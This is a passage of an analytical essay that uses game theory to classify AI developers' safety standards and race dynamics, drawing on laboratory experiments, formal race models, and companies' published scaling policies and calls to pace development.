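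Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet looked at each player's five previous pairings to separate this learning from the lingering influence of the last partner. Players were about 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate later if they had met someone who cooperated without a fine rather than someone who defected without one. Meeting someone who cooperated under a fine raised the chance by only about 5 points. Defection under a fine was especially discouraging, because it meant that even the fine had not been enough. These figures are rough because they come from 46 people in three sessions, but their order is what one would expect from people drawing sensible conclusions.

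An authority that fines defectors for a year and then stops may leave people unsure whether their neighbours ever cooperated willingly or only to avoid the fine. This doubt matters less in a coordination game. In Masiliūnas's experiment, the groups that reached the better equilibrium under easier conditions stayed there when the old conditions returned. They did so because each player gained by cooperating as long as the others did, whatever the others' reasons.

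### Larger penalties and the choice of game

When a small penalty isn't enough, a group can adopt one large enough to make contributing the best choice for a selfish player. Tyran and Feld tested such a penalty, and students contributed more than 90 per cent of their points whether or not they had voted for it. A vote seems to matter most when the penalty still leaves people dependent on each other's goodwill or expectations.

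Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman's fine on lone defectors lies between these cases, because players still had to predict what their partners would do. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that the experiment was mainly meant to show that such a fine has more effect on players who choose it than on players who have no say. Many players voted against fines at first, perhaps because they needed practice in choosing rules. When Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster let groups vote on a fine before each of five rounds, only two of the twenty groups were still playing the dilemma at the end.

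In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, practice did not always help. Groups voted four times on whether to play the dilemma or the tipping game. Support for the cheaper tipping game, which paid as much as the dilemma if everyone contributed, rose from 57 per cent in the first vote to 91 per cent in the last. Support for the costlier one, which paid 8 instead of 10 if everyone contributed, rose only from 11 to 51 per cent.

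Players who had earned relatively well in the dilemma were less likely to vote to leave it, yet every group that switched did better. The groups that switched may have differed from those that stayed, so this doesn't prove that the others would have gained by switching. But Barrett and Dannenberg also found that, among players who voted for the dilemma both before and after their group outvoted them, three-quarters earned more in the tipping game than in the dilemma.

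Barrett and Dannenberg have international agreements in mind. Every country is tempted to exceed a limit on its emissions. A common technology standard may cost more than the cheapest way of cutting emissions, but if the technology becomes more useful as others adopt it, each country may want to keep to the standard once enough others do. Negotiators who assume everyone will comply with either agreement will tend to choose the emissions limit, just as many of the students chose the dilemma.

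## Deciding which game AI developers are in

Governments, customers and rival firms ask AI developers to follow several kinds of safety standards, from common ways of reporting test results to limits on how fast they build more capable systems. Whether a small penalty for breaking a standard is worth announcing depends on which game the developers are in. Nobody has a payoff table for the AI industry, but an analyst can mostly work out which game it is by asking two questions.

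### Two questions about a developer

Would the developer keep the standard if it were sure that all its rivals would? Would it keep the standard if it were sure that none would?

| If all rivals keep it | If no rival keeps it | Game | What a weak announcement can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps it** | Keeps it | Keeping it is dominant | Little, because developers comply anyway |
| **Keeps it** | Breaks it | Stag hunt | Move everyone to compliance |
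| **Breaks it** | Keeps it | Hawk/Dove | Settle who complies, but not get everyone to |
| **Breaks it** | Breaks it | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Little, if developers care only about their own payoffs |

In the earlier notation, a developer follows the standard when its rivals do if the expected penalty exceeds *g*, and follows it when they don't if the expected penalty exceeds *l*.

A developer that would break the standard whether or not the others comply may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if all the developers would be better off with everyone complying than with no one complying. In that case, they have a reason to lobby for a binding rule. If they would all prefer that everyone ignore the standard, the game is a deadlock, and they have a reason to lobby against such a rule. The developers then have no problem to solve among themselves, though the public may still have one.

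Asking developers directly won't settle which game they are in, because a firm that intends to race can always claim it would stop if the others did. The answers may also differ between firms. With several rivals, a firm may comply if most of them do, so the critical share of complying rivals also matters.

### Reporting formats, testing and limits on pace

Suppose an industry body proposes a common format for reporting safety test results. Once customers, insurers and regulators are used to it, a developer that reports differently has to explain its numbers to all of them. A developer would therefore use the format if its rivals did, but would have little reason to if none did. Each developer may prefer the format closest to its own, in which case the game is a battle of the sexes, like the contract story in McAdams and Nadler's experiment. Either way, a public announcement could settle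 which format they use, and no developer would then gain by switching. But if the format forces developers to reveal embarrassing results, those that have such results gain by departing from it.

Scholars of international relations have made a similar distinction between agreements. Arthur Stein argued in 1982 that agreements that only coordinate what states do are largely self-enforcing, while those that ask states to forgo a gain from cheating need monitoring. Duncan Snidal added in 1985 that states may bargain hard over which convention to adopt, even if none would abandon it afterwards. In 2001 Kenneth Abbott and Snidal applied the distinction to international standards. Standards that make products compatible tend to be self-enforcing, but standards that limit harm to outsiders usually aren't.

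Costly testing before release looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a coordination game. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a careful developer pays for the testing and may also lose the advantages of being first, such as customers who find it hard to switch and early access to scarce chips and staff. But the paper acknowledges that later entrants often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and the market's response. If that is true of AI, a developer gains much less by skipping tests.

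Existing penalties and reputations can also change which game developers are in. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that testing a model costs a developer 1. Skipping the tests gains the developer 3 in sales if its rival tests, and avoids a loss of 3 if its rival skips them too. But an untested model sometimes fails, which costs its developer 2 on average. Skipping the tests is then worth 2 whatever the rival does. Both developers would be better off if both tested, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Because *g* and *l* are equal, no flat penalty can turn it into a coordination game.

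Now suppose customers and courts judge an untested model more harshly when every other model has been tested, so that the average loss from a failure is 5 instead of 2. Skipping testing now leaves a developer worse off by 1 if its rival tests, but still better off by 2 if its rival skips. The game has become a stag hunt, in which a developer does better by testing only if the probability that its rival will test is above 2/3. A testing standard can therefore start as a prisoner's dilemma and become a coordination game as people come to expect testing.

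Limits on pace are the hardest to classify, because a developer that slows down may give up the lead it is competing for but also reduces a danger to itself. Economists and others have built formal models of AI races to work out which effect matters more.

### Safety as a handicap in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team that avoids disaster is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

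*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the solution for teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which would be worth about 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 for losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.4, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. The runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, and winning would then be worth 0.2, the same as losing. The leader wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

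In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the top two teams are level and would mind losing to each other at all, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain, even though every team would then lose everything. The risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't make the race a stag hunt as long as each team can win the prize by being slightly less careful than its rival.

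Bova and colleagues studied one way to shrink the prize, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the teams in this example pledged half, and considered a donation 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, the effective value of *e* would fall to about 0.28 and the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.72.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely, four of which change the payoffs *g* and *l* used earlier. Larger shared gains from cooperation reduce *g*, as do smaller gains from exploiting a rival who cooperates. A smaller loss from cooperating alone reduces *l*, as does a larger shared loss when everyone defects. The fifth condition, trust, changes only how likely a developer thinks the others are to cooperate. In a single encounter between self-interested developers, trust helps only if *g* is already below zero.

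They also use "collective action problem" loosely enough to cover both games. A stricter definition requires that each player gain by defecting whatever the others do. Theirs requires only that each player gain by defecting if the others act as it expects, which is also true of hunters who all expect one another to chase hares. A reader who sees AI development called a collective action problem therefore still doesn't know whether trust would solve it.

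*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when safety and speed conflict. In its model, two developers work through a series of steps towards a large prize. An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. When the prize matters far more than income earned along the way, developers as a group are better off all being safe if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but they settle on safety only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). Han and colleagues call the range between these limits the dilemma zone. If unsafe developers are 50 per cent faster, it runs from 33 to 78 per cent.

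Simplified payoffs that reproduce both limits suggest that this zone contains two different games. Each payoff is the share of the prize won, adjusted for how quickly it arrives. Two safe developers get 0.5 each on average. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets 1.5(1 − *p*) and leaves its rival with nothing, while two unsafe developers get 0.75(1 − *p*) each. A developer therefore always prefers to be unsafe if its rival is unsafe, but prefers to be safe if its rival is safe and *p* is above 67 per cent. So the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 33 and 67 per cent and in a stag hunt when it is higher, although safety becomes risk dominant only at 78 per cent.

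These payoffs also assume that a safe developer gains nothing when its unsafe rival fails. If the survivor could win the prize, a risk of 60 per cent would make the race Hawk/Dove. A developer would get 0.6 from being unsafe and 0.5 from being safe if its rival were safe, but 0.48 from being unsafe and 0.6 from being safe if its rival were unsafe. Which game developers are in therefore depends heavily on whether an accident at one company ruins the others or lets them win the prize.

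When the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, both developers do better if both are unsafe than if both are safe, so the game is a deadlock. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and warn that regulation there could reduce welfare. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out any harm to the public.

By contrast, they found that when the prize is a long way off and income from each step matters more, safe developers tend to do well against unsafe ones, unless both the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught are low. A government that doesn't know how long the race will last may therefore not know whether developers need restraining.

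### When firms can race or pace

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers choose their safety level once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A speed of 1 means racing and a speed of 0 means pausing. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability.

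A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage the technology. It rises at a constant speed *v* between 0 and 1, and neither firm can affect it. The frontier poses no danger while it is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which stays constant or rises as the frontier moves further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

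Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by *α*, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by *β*, where *α* is larger than *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate *α* − *β*. If both pace, keeping level with the safety threshold, it grows at rate *v*(*α* − *β*).

In the simplest case, the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If two firms start level with each other and with the threshold, racing together adds (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*) to their profit growth compared with pacing together. They prefer racing together if the hazard is lower than that amount.

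If a firm has a small lead over a rival that will race regardless, it can hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up. The firm avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − *v*)*α* in profit growth, because the rival keeps advancing either way. It prefers to race if the hazard is below that higher amount.

| Disaster hazard | What Fudenberg and Koh find |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*)** | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not |
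| **Between the two cutoffs** | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| **Above (1 − *v*)*α*** | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing in every situation is not |

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *v* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The equivalent constant hazard is 0.9, and the firms discount the future at a rate of 3. Measured against their initial profits, firms that are level at the threshold get 0.40 each by pacing forever and about 0.345 by racing. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by pacing until the rival draws level, so it races, even though both firms would prefer to pace.

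The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *v*)*β*, so the intermediate region exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other, and it shrinks as safety research speeds up. If *v* rose to 0.9 in this example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing would become possible at much lower hazards because the firms would gain less from racing.

Pacing is an equilibrium here because each firm can respond to the other. For example, firms can sustain it if each paces as long as the other does and races forever once the other races. However, even firms that would cooperate at the threshold may race if the frontier is already far above it. They would lose too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up, and the systems they had already built would remain dangerous in the meantime. An agreement on pace may therefore work only if firms reach it early.

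The low-hazard region is a deadlock by the test above, because both firms earn more when both race. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. The firms may therefore accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else. If they also cared about harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### Hidden capabilities

A developer may use a new system internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead throughout the lag, before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

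Firms can't sustain pacing at low hazards, however short the lag is, but at high hazards they can sustain it with any lag. At intermediate hazards, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the profit figures from the example and a constant hazard above the threshold, the formula puts the limit on the lag at about 0.6 units of time for a hazard of 0.9 and 0.2 for a hazard of 0.7. Secrecy undermines pacing most when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

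If the lag at an intermediate hazard exceeds the limit, both firms would still be better off pacing together, but each would gain by racing whatever the other did, so secrecy turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Whether a developer would keep a standard if its rivals did therefore depends partly on how soon they would notice a violation. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies could shorten the lag.

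By contrast, *Racing to the precipice* finds that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The two results are compatible. If a team chooses its safety level only once, learning that a rival is close can only give it a reason to cut corners. Firms that can respond to each other can use the same information to detect cheating. Transparency may therefore help when developers are trying to pace development and do harm when they aren't.

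Fudenberg and Koh don't study announced penalties, so what follows is an inference from their model. A penalty too weak to change the payoffs much should matter most at intermediate hazards, where each firm wants to do what the other does and they may settle on either racing or pacing. At low hazards, firms prefer to race together, so telling each that the other will slow down achieves nothing. At high hazards, a firm in the lead has its own reason to slow down.

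The upper boundary is less clear when capabilities are hidden. With any lag, a less demanding definition of equilibrium allows both firms to race from the start even when the hazard is high, so an announcement might help there too. Nobody has measured *α*, *β*, *v* or the hazard for real developers, so a regulator can't use the model to determine which region those developers are in.

### A private prize or a shared catastrophe

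People who think AI development is a prisoner's dilemma emphasise how much the winner would gain. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them before disagreeing. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable, because a few months' lead could be decisive and everyone would fear that others were about to break away. Hunter Ash contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can hold in reserve to deter an attack. He argued that if a rival secretly builds a superior AI system and keeps control of it, it is too late to retaliate.

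Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of developers ignoring the danger they impose on each other. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent.

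Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 per cent of that gap in risk, or 69 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead. These shares are smaller if Gan first makes each lab count the full danger it creates. Averaging over the two orders of making these changes gives 65 and 44 per cent respectively. Gan also finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

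Those numbers don't measure how strong the contest is. Gan took the 75 per cent risk from another group's scenario, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then set the effect of speed on the prize to produce that share. The exercise does show that impatience and neglect of the risk to others could not by themselves explain such fast racing. In the model, the labs also choose their research shares only once, so none can promise to slow down if the others do.

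*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) goes further and claims that defection is dominant in AI development, but its argument is less convincing. It also treats defection as dominant in bank runs, which, as McAdams pointed out, fit the stag hunt better.

The argument that AI developers are in a stag hunt starts from how much each would lose in a catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models two sides deciding whether to build a superintelligent AI system. If neither builds, both get 0. If one side wins the race and keeps control of the system, it gets *W* and its rival gets −*W*. If the winner loses control, both get −*D*. Each side has an even chance of winning if both build, and the winner loses control with probability *p*.

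If its rival pauses, a side gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* on average by building and 0 by pausing, so it prefers to pause when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If its rival builds, it does better to build too, unless disaster is certain. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below that threshold and a stag hunt when *p* is above it. The threshold is 10 per cent if a loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

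The arithmetic is correct, but an agreement may still be hard to reach just above that point. For pausing to be worthwhile, a side must believe that the other will pause with a probability of at least (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). If *D* is nine times *W*, that probability is about 81 per cent for a side that puts the risk at 12 per cent, and about 44 per cent for one that puts it at 20 per cent.

Ash's fear of losing matters here too. According to the essay, making defeat worse can't turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise how sure each side must be that the other will pause. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a side that put the risk at 20 per cent would need to be about 62 per cent sure the other would pause, instead of 44 per cent. People who stress the danger of falling behind may therefore be right that pausing takes a lot of trust, even if they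 are wrong about which game it is.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports both views. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though achieving the technology has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer in a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win.

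UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, reports that if one firm in the model can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals slow down too. Such a commitment can leave every firm better off. This resembles a stag hunt in that caution by one firm makes caution more attractive to the others, though it doesn't by itself prove that there are two equilibria. The commitment has to be credible because rivals have little reason to slow down if the firm can quietly reverse its decision.

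Which game AI developers are in depends on their options as well as on the size of a possible catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can win by cutting safety slightly. In the essay's model, the only alternative to pausing is to build and accept the full risk, which makes restraint much more attractive. Real developers' choice probably lies between these extremes. A standard with a clear line that rivals can check, such as a ban on training above a certain scale, comes closer to the essay's all-or-nothing choice than a general duty to be careful does.

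### Different beliefs and rivals outside the agreement

Developers can also disagree about how dangerous the race is. Suppose one puts the risk at 20 per cent and another at 5 per cent, and both think a loss of control would be nine times as bad as winning is good. The cautious developer is in a stag hunt. The sceptical developer gains 0.5*W* by building even if its rival pauses, so it always builds. If the cautious developer knows this, it builds too, so one sceptic is enough to prevent cooperation. The sceptic would be willing to pause alongside its rival only if the expected penalty for building were more than half the prize.

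Even developers who agree about the risk may not know that they do. The essay reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given probabilities of 10 per cent or more for an AI takeover, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the risk is above zero. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at exactly 10 per cent. These statements also don't reveal how bad each developer considers a catastrophe compared with victory. Public evidence about the danger could therefore change a sceptic's estimate of the payoffs, which a weak penalty can't do.

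A rival outside the agreement raises a similar problem. In the essay's model, a developer is never better off pausing when its rival is certain to build. With several developers, one determined outsider who could win the race may therefore lead all the others to keep building.

An outsider who is well behind is less of a threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can pace while its rival closes the gap. If the leader is a year ahead at racing speed and the safety threshold rises at half that speed, the leader can pace for two years before the outsider catches up. The outsider will probably not slow down in the meantime. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

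Whether the insiders should use those two years depends on how likely they are to improve safety research or bring the outsider into the agreement in that time. If neither is likely, they would give up their lead and then face the same race against a stronger rival.

Bova and colleagues suggest that a pledge to share profits could take effect only once every competitor has signed. A limit on the pace of development could have the same condition. A developer could then sign without fear of being the only one to slow down, but a rival could still sign and cheat, or an unknown competitor could keep racing.

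## What a laboratory race and developers' conduct reveal

A laboratory race can show how people behave when the payoffs are known. Nobody knows the payoffs real AI developers face, but their policies, pledges and pauses give some idea of which game they think they are playing.

### A race with a private risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player chose either Safe, to move one step forward, or Unsafe, to move 1.5 steps. A race lasted nine rounds on average, but players never knew which round would be the last.

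The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The rounds themselves paid little. Per round, players got 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race faced no risk of a setback, but they had only a few points to lose.

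Suppose each player either always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe. The table shows a player's average earnings from a whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag hunt |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag hunt |

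When the maximum risk is below about 51.5 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Between 51.5 and about 92 per cent, both being safe is also an equilibrium, and above 92 per cent it is the only one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma between about 13 and 51.5 per cent, a range the experiment did not include.

The groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent were both in a stag hunt by this reckoning, but their belief thresholds were very different. At 60 per cent, a player should be safe only if there is at least a 68 per cent chance that the rival will be safe. At 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance is enough. One would therefore expect much safer play in the 90 per cent group.

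### What the players did

The two groups behaved almost identically, each choosing Unsafe 56 per cent of the time from the second round on. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people choose Unsafe less often. With about 240 participants in total, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of ten percentage points. People who chose bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

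In the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. Its difference from the other two groups is hard to interpret because the researchers added this group after seeing how the others had behaved. About 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent where the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 43 per cent where it was 90 per cent. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no significant difference between this group and the other two.

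The table also leaves out plans that mix the two choices. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that one choice carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* face the same temptation to win by being slightly less careful than their rivals.

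Fernández Domingos and Han therefore considered two more plans, which start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's previous choice. With these available, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 10 and 60 per cent, only the plans that start with Unsafe are equilibria. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other.

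This fuller analysis also predicts much safer play at 90 per cent than at 60. In a simulated population where successful plans spread quickly, Unsafe choices almost disappeared once the risk was high enough. The researchers could match what people did only by giving payoffs very little influence and adding more random changes of plan. The payoffs therefore predicted behaviour poorly, even though everyone in the game could read them.

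A player's choices were more closely related to what the rival had just done. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe, which would raise a 45 per cent chance to about 66 per cent.

The evidence that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this difference was statistically significant in one analysis but not in another. The effect of position is also hard to isolate because choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so those who take risks throughout tend to lead.

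Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. Still, the finding about rivals' choices is not surprising, because copying a rival is also common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

### A setback compared with an announced penalty

The setback resembles an announced penalty because both players knew the possible size and likelihood of the loss in advance. A regulator that sometimes confiscated a careless winner's earnings could create the same payoffs.

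But the experiment did not test whether announcing a penalty changes behaviour. Every group faced a possible setback, so there was no comparison group without one. Raising the maximum risk also made Unsafe less profitable, so even a clear effect could have been ordinary deterrence. No authority imposed the loss or condemned the choice, although the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe" may have implied some disapproval. A non-deterrent penalty would have to be far smaller than a 60 per cent chance of losing everything, or be offset by a payment.

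The copying suggests that an announcement at the start of a race could matter if it led both players to begin with Safe. Each would then see the other choose Safe and have some reason to choose it again. But a single Unsafe choice could undo this, because the rival might copy that too.

### Policies that depend on rivals

AI developers can put similar conditions in writing. Anthropic used to promise certain safeguards whatever its rivals did. Its old policy matched safeguards to levels of capability and came with a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that commitment with three promises that depend on what competitors do.

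| Situation | Promise | Game it fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor is close** | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone | Hardly a game, since no rival can exploit the delay |
| **Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk** | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until able to | Stag hunt |
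| **A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply** | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Adopting it may be dominant once a rival has shown that it works |

Anthropic blames a collective action problem for the change. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. By this argument, even a developer that cared only about the public might keep racing.

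Under the second promise, Anthropic would keep the standard if all its rivals did, but it makes no such promise if none did. By the two questions used earlier to identify a game, this is a stag hunt with a critical share of 100 per cent. If there were five relevant rivals, each independently 80 per cent likely to have strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be about 33 per cent.

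None of Anthropic's three promises requires it to delay in a close race where some rivals are careful and others aren't. Anthropic also requires strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. The promises may therefore seldom take effect, even if Anthropic is sincere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

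The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This clause also fits a stag hunt, but it concerns what happens when cooperation fails. If several developers had such clauses, one careless release could lower standards across the industry, much as one Unsafe choice tended to lead to another in the laboratory.

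A company that drops an unconditional commitment may also lose some influence over its rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution can slow its rivals down. Anthropic's old commitment was never fully credible in that sense, because the company could revise it, but rivals may have paid attention anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies produced similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

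If so, publishing a safety policy looks like a coordination game, or like something each company would have done anyway once customers and governments started asking for one. A company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by pausing, so publication doesn't show that rivals would follow a company that slowed down.

### Calls to slow down together

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules. The next month, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the request.

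Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories don't believe any developer is in a position to slow down alone. The article calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company that slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a developer would still want to race if all its rivals had slowed down, which the article doesn't address.

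The petition is evidence against a deadlock, since developers who would all rather keep racing have no reason to ask for a slowdown. But the evidence is weak, because employees don't decide what their companies do and signing requires little of them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that each company first give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei said the others needed coordination within the industry and between governments.

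OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. One would expect one company to follow another in a stag hunt, but OpenAI might also have followed Anthropic because embedded evaluators are worth having whatever rivals do, or because it wanted to avoid looking less careful than Anthropic. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know whether OpenAI would dismiss its evaluators if Anthropic dismissed its own.

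Amodei offered to accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, a step that burdens a developer relatively little, but made the more burdensome step, limits on pace, depend on others. That suggests he sees evaluators as worthwhile whatever rivals do, and limits on pace as either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Evaluators could also help with limits on pace by shortening the delay before rivals notice cheating, a delay that matters a good deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

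In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks a company acting alone can improve standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top".

Recruits change the payoffs. A company that adopts the practice gains staff if its rival hasn't adopted it, and avoids losing them if its rival has. If good staff are worth more than what a company gives up by adopting the practice, adopting it is the dominant strategy, and the companies don't need an agreement. This can work for a published policy or an outside evaluator, but few companies would give up a year's lead to attract recruits.

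The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. His main objection is that even the best current practice is far from adequate. If he is right, a company can win the race to the top without making the race to superintelligence much safer.

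By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord had encouraged similar steps elsewhere. Amodei now wanted legislation, including limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. But he still thought stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Taken literally, this means stopping would be Anthropic's dominant strategy if the danger were high enough, but at lower levels its choice depends on its rivals.

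### Agreement on different things

People who support "pacing" may disagree about what companies would have to do. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei's call but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. A standard that applied only to releases would be easier to check, but companies would continue to race internally, where rivals can see the least of their work.

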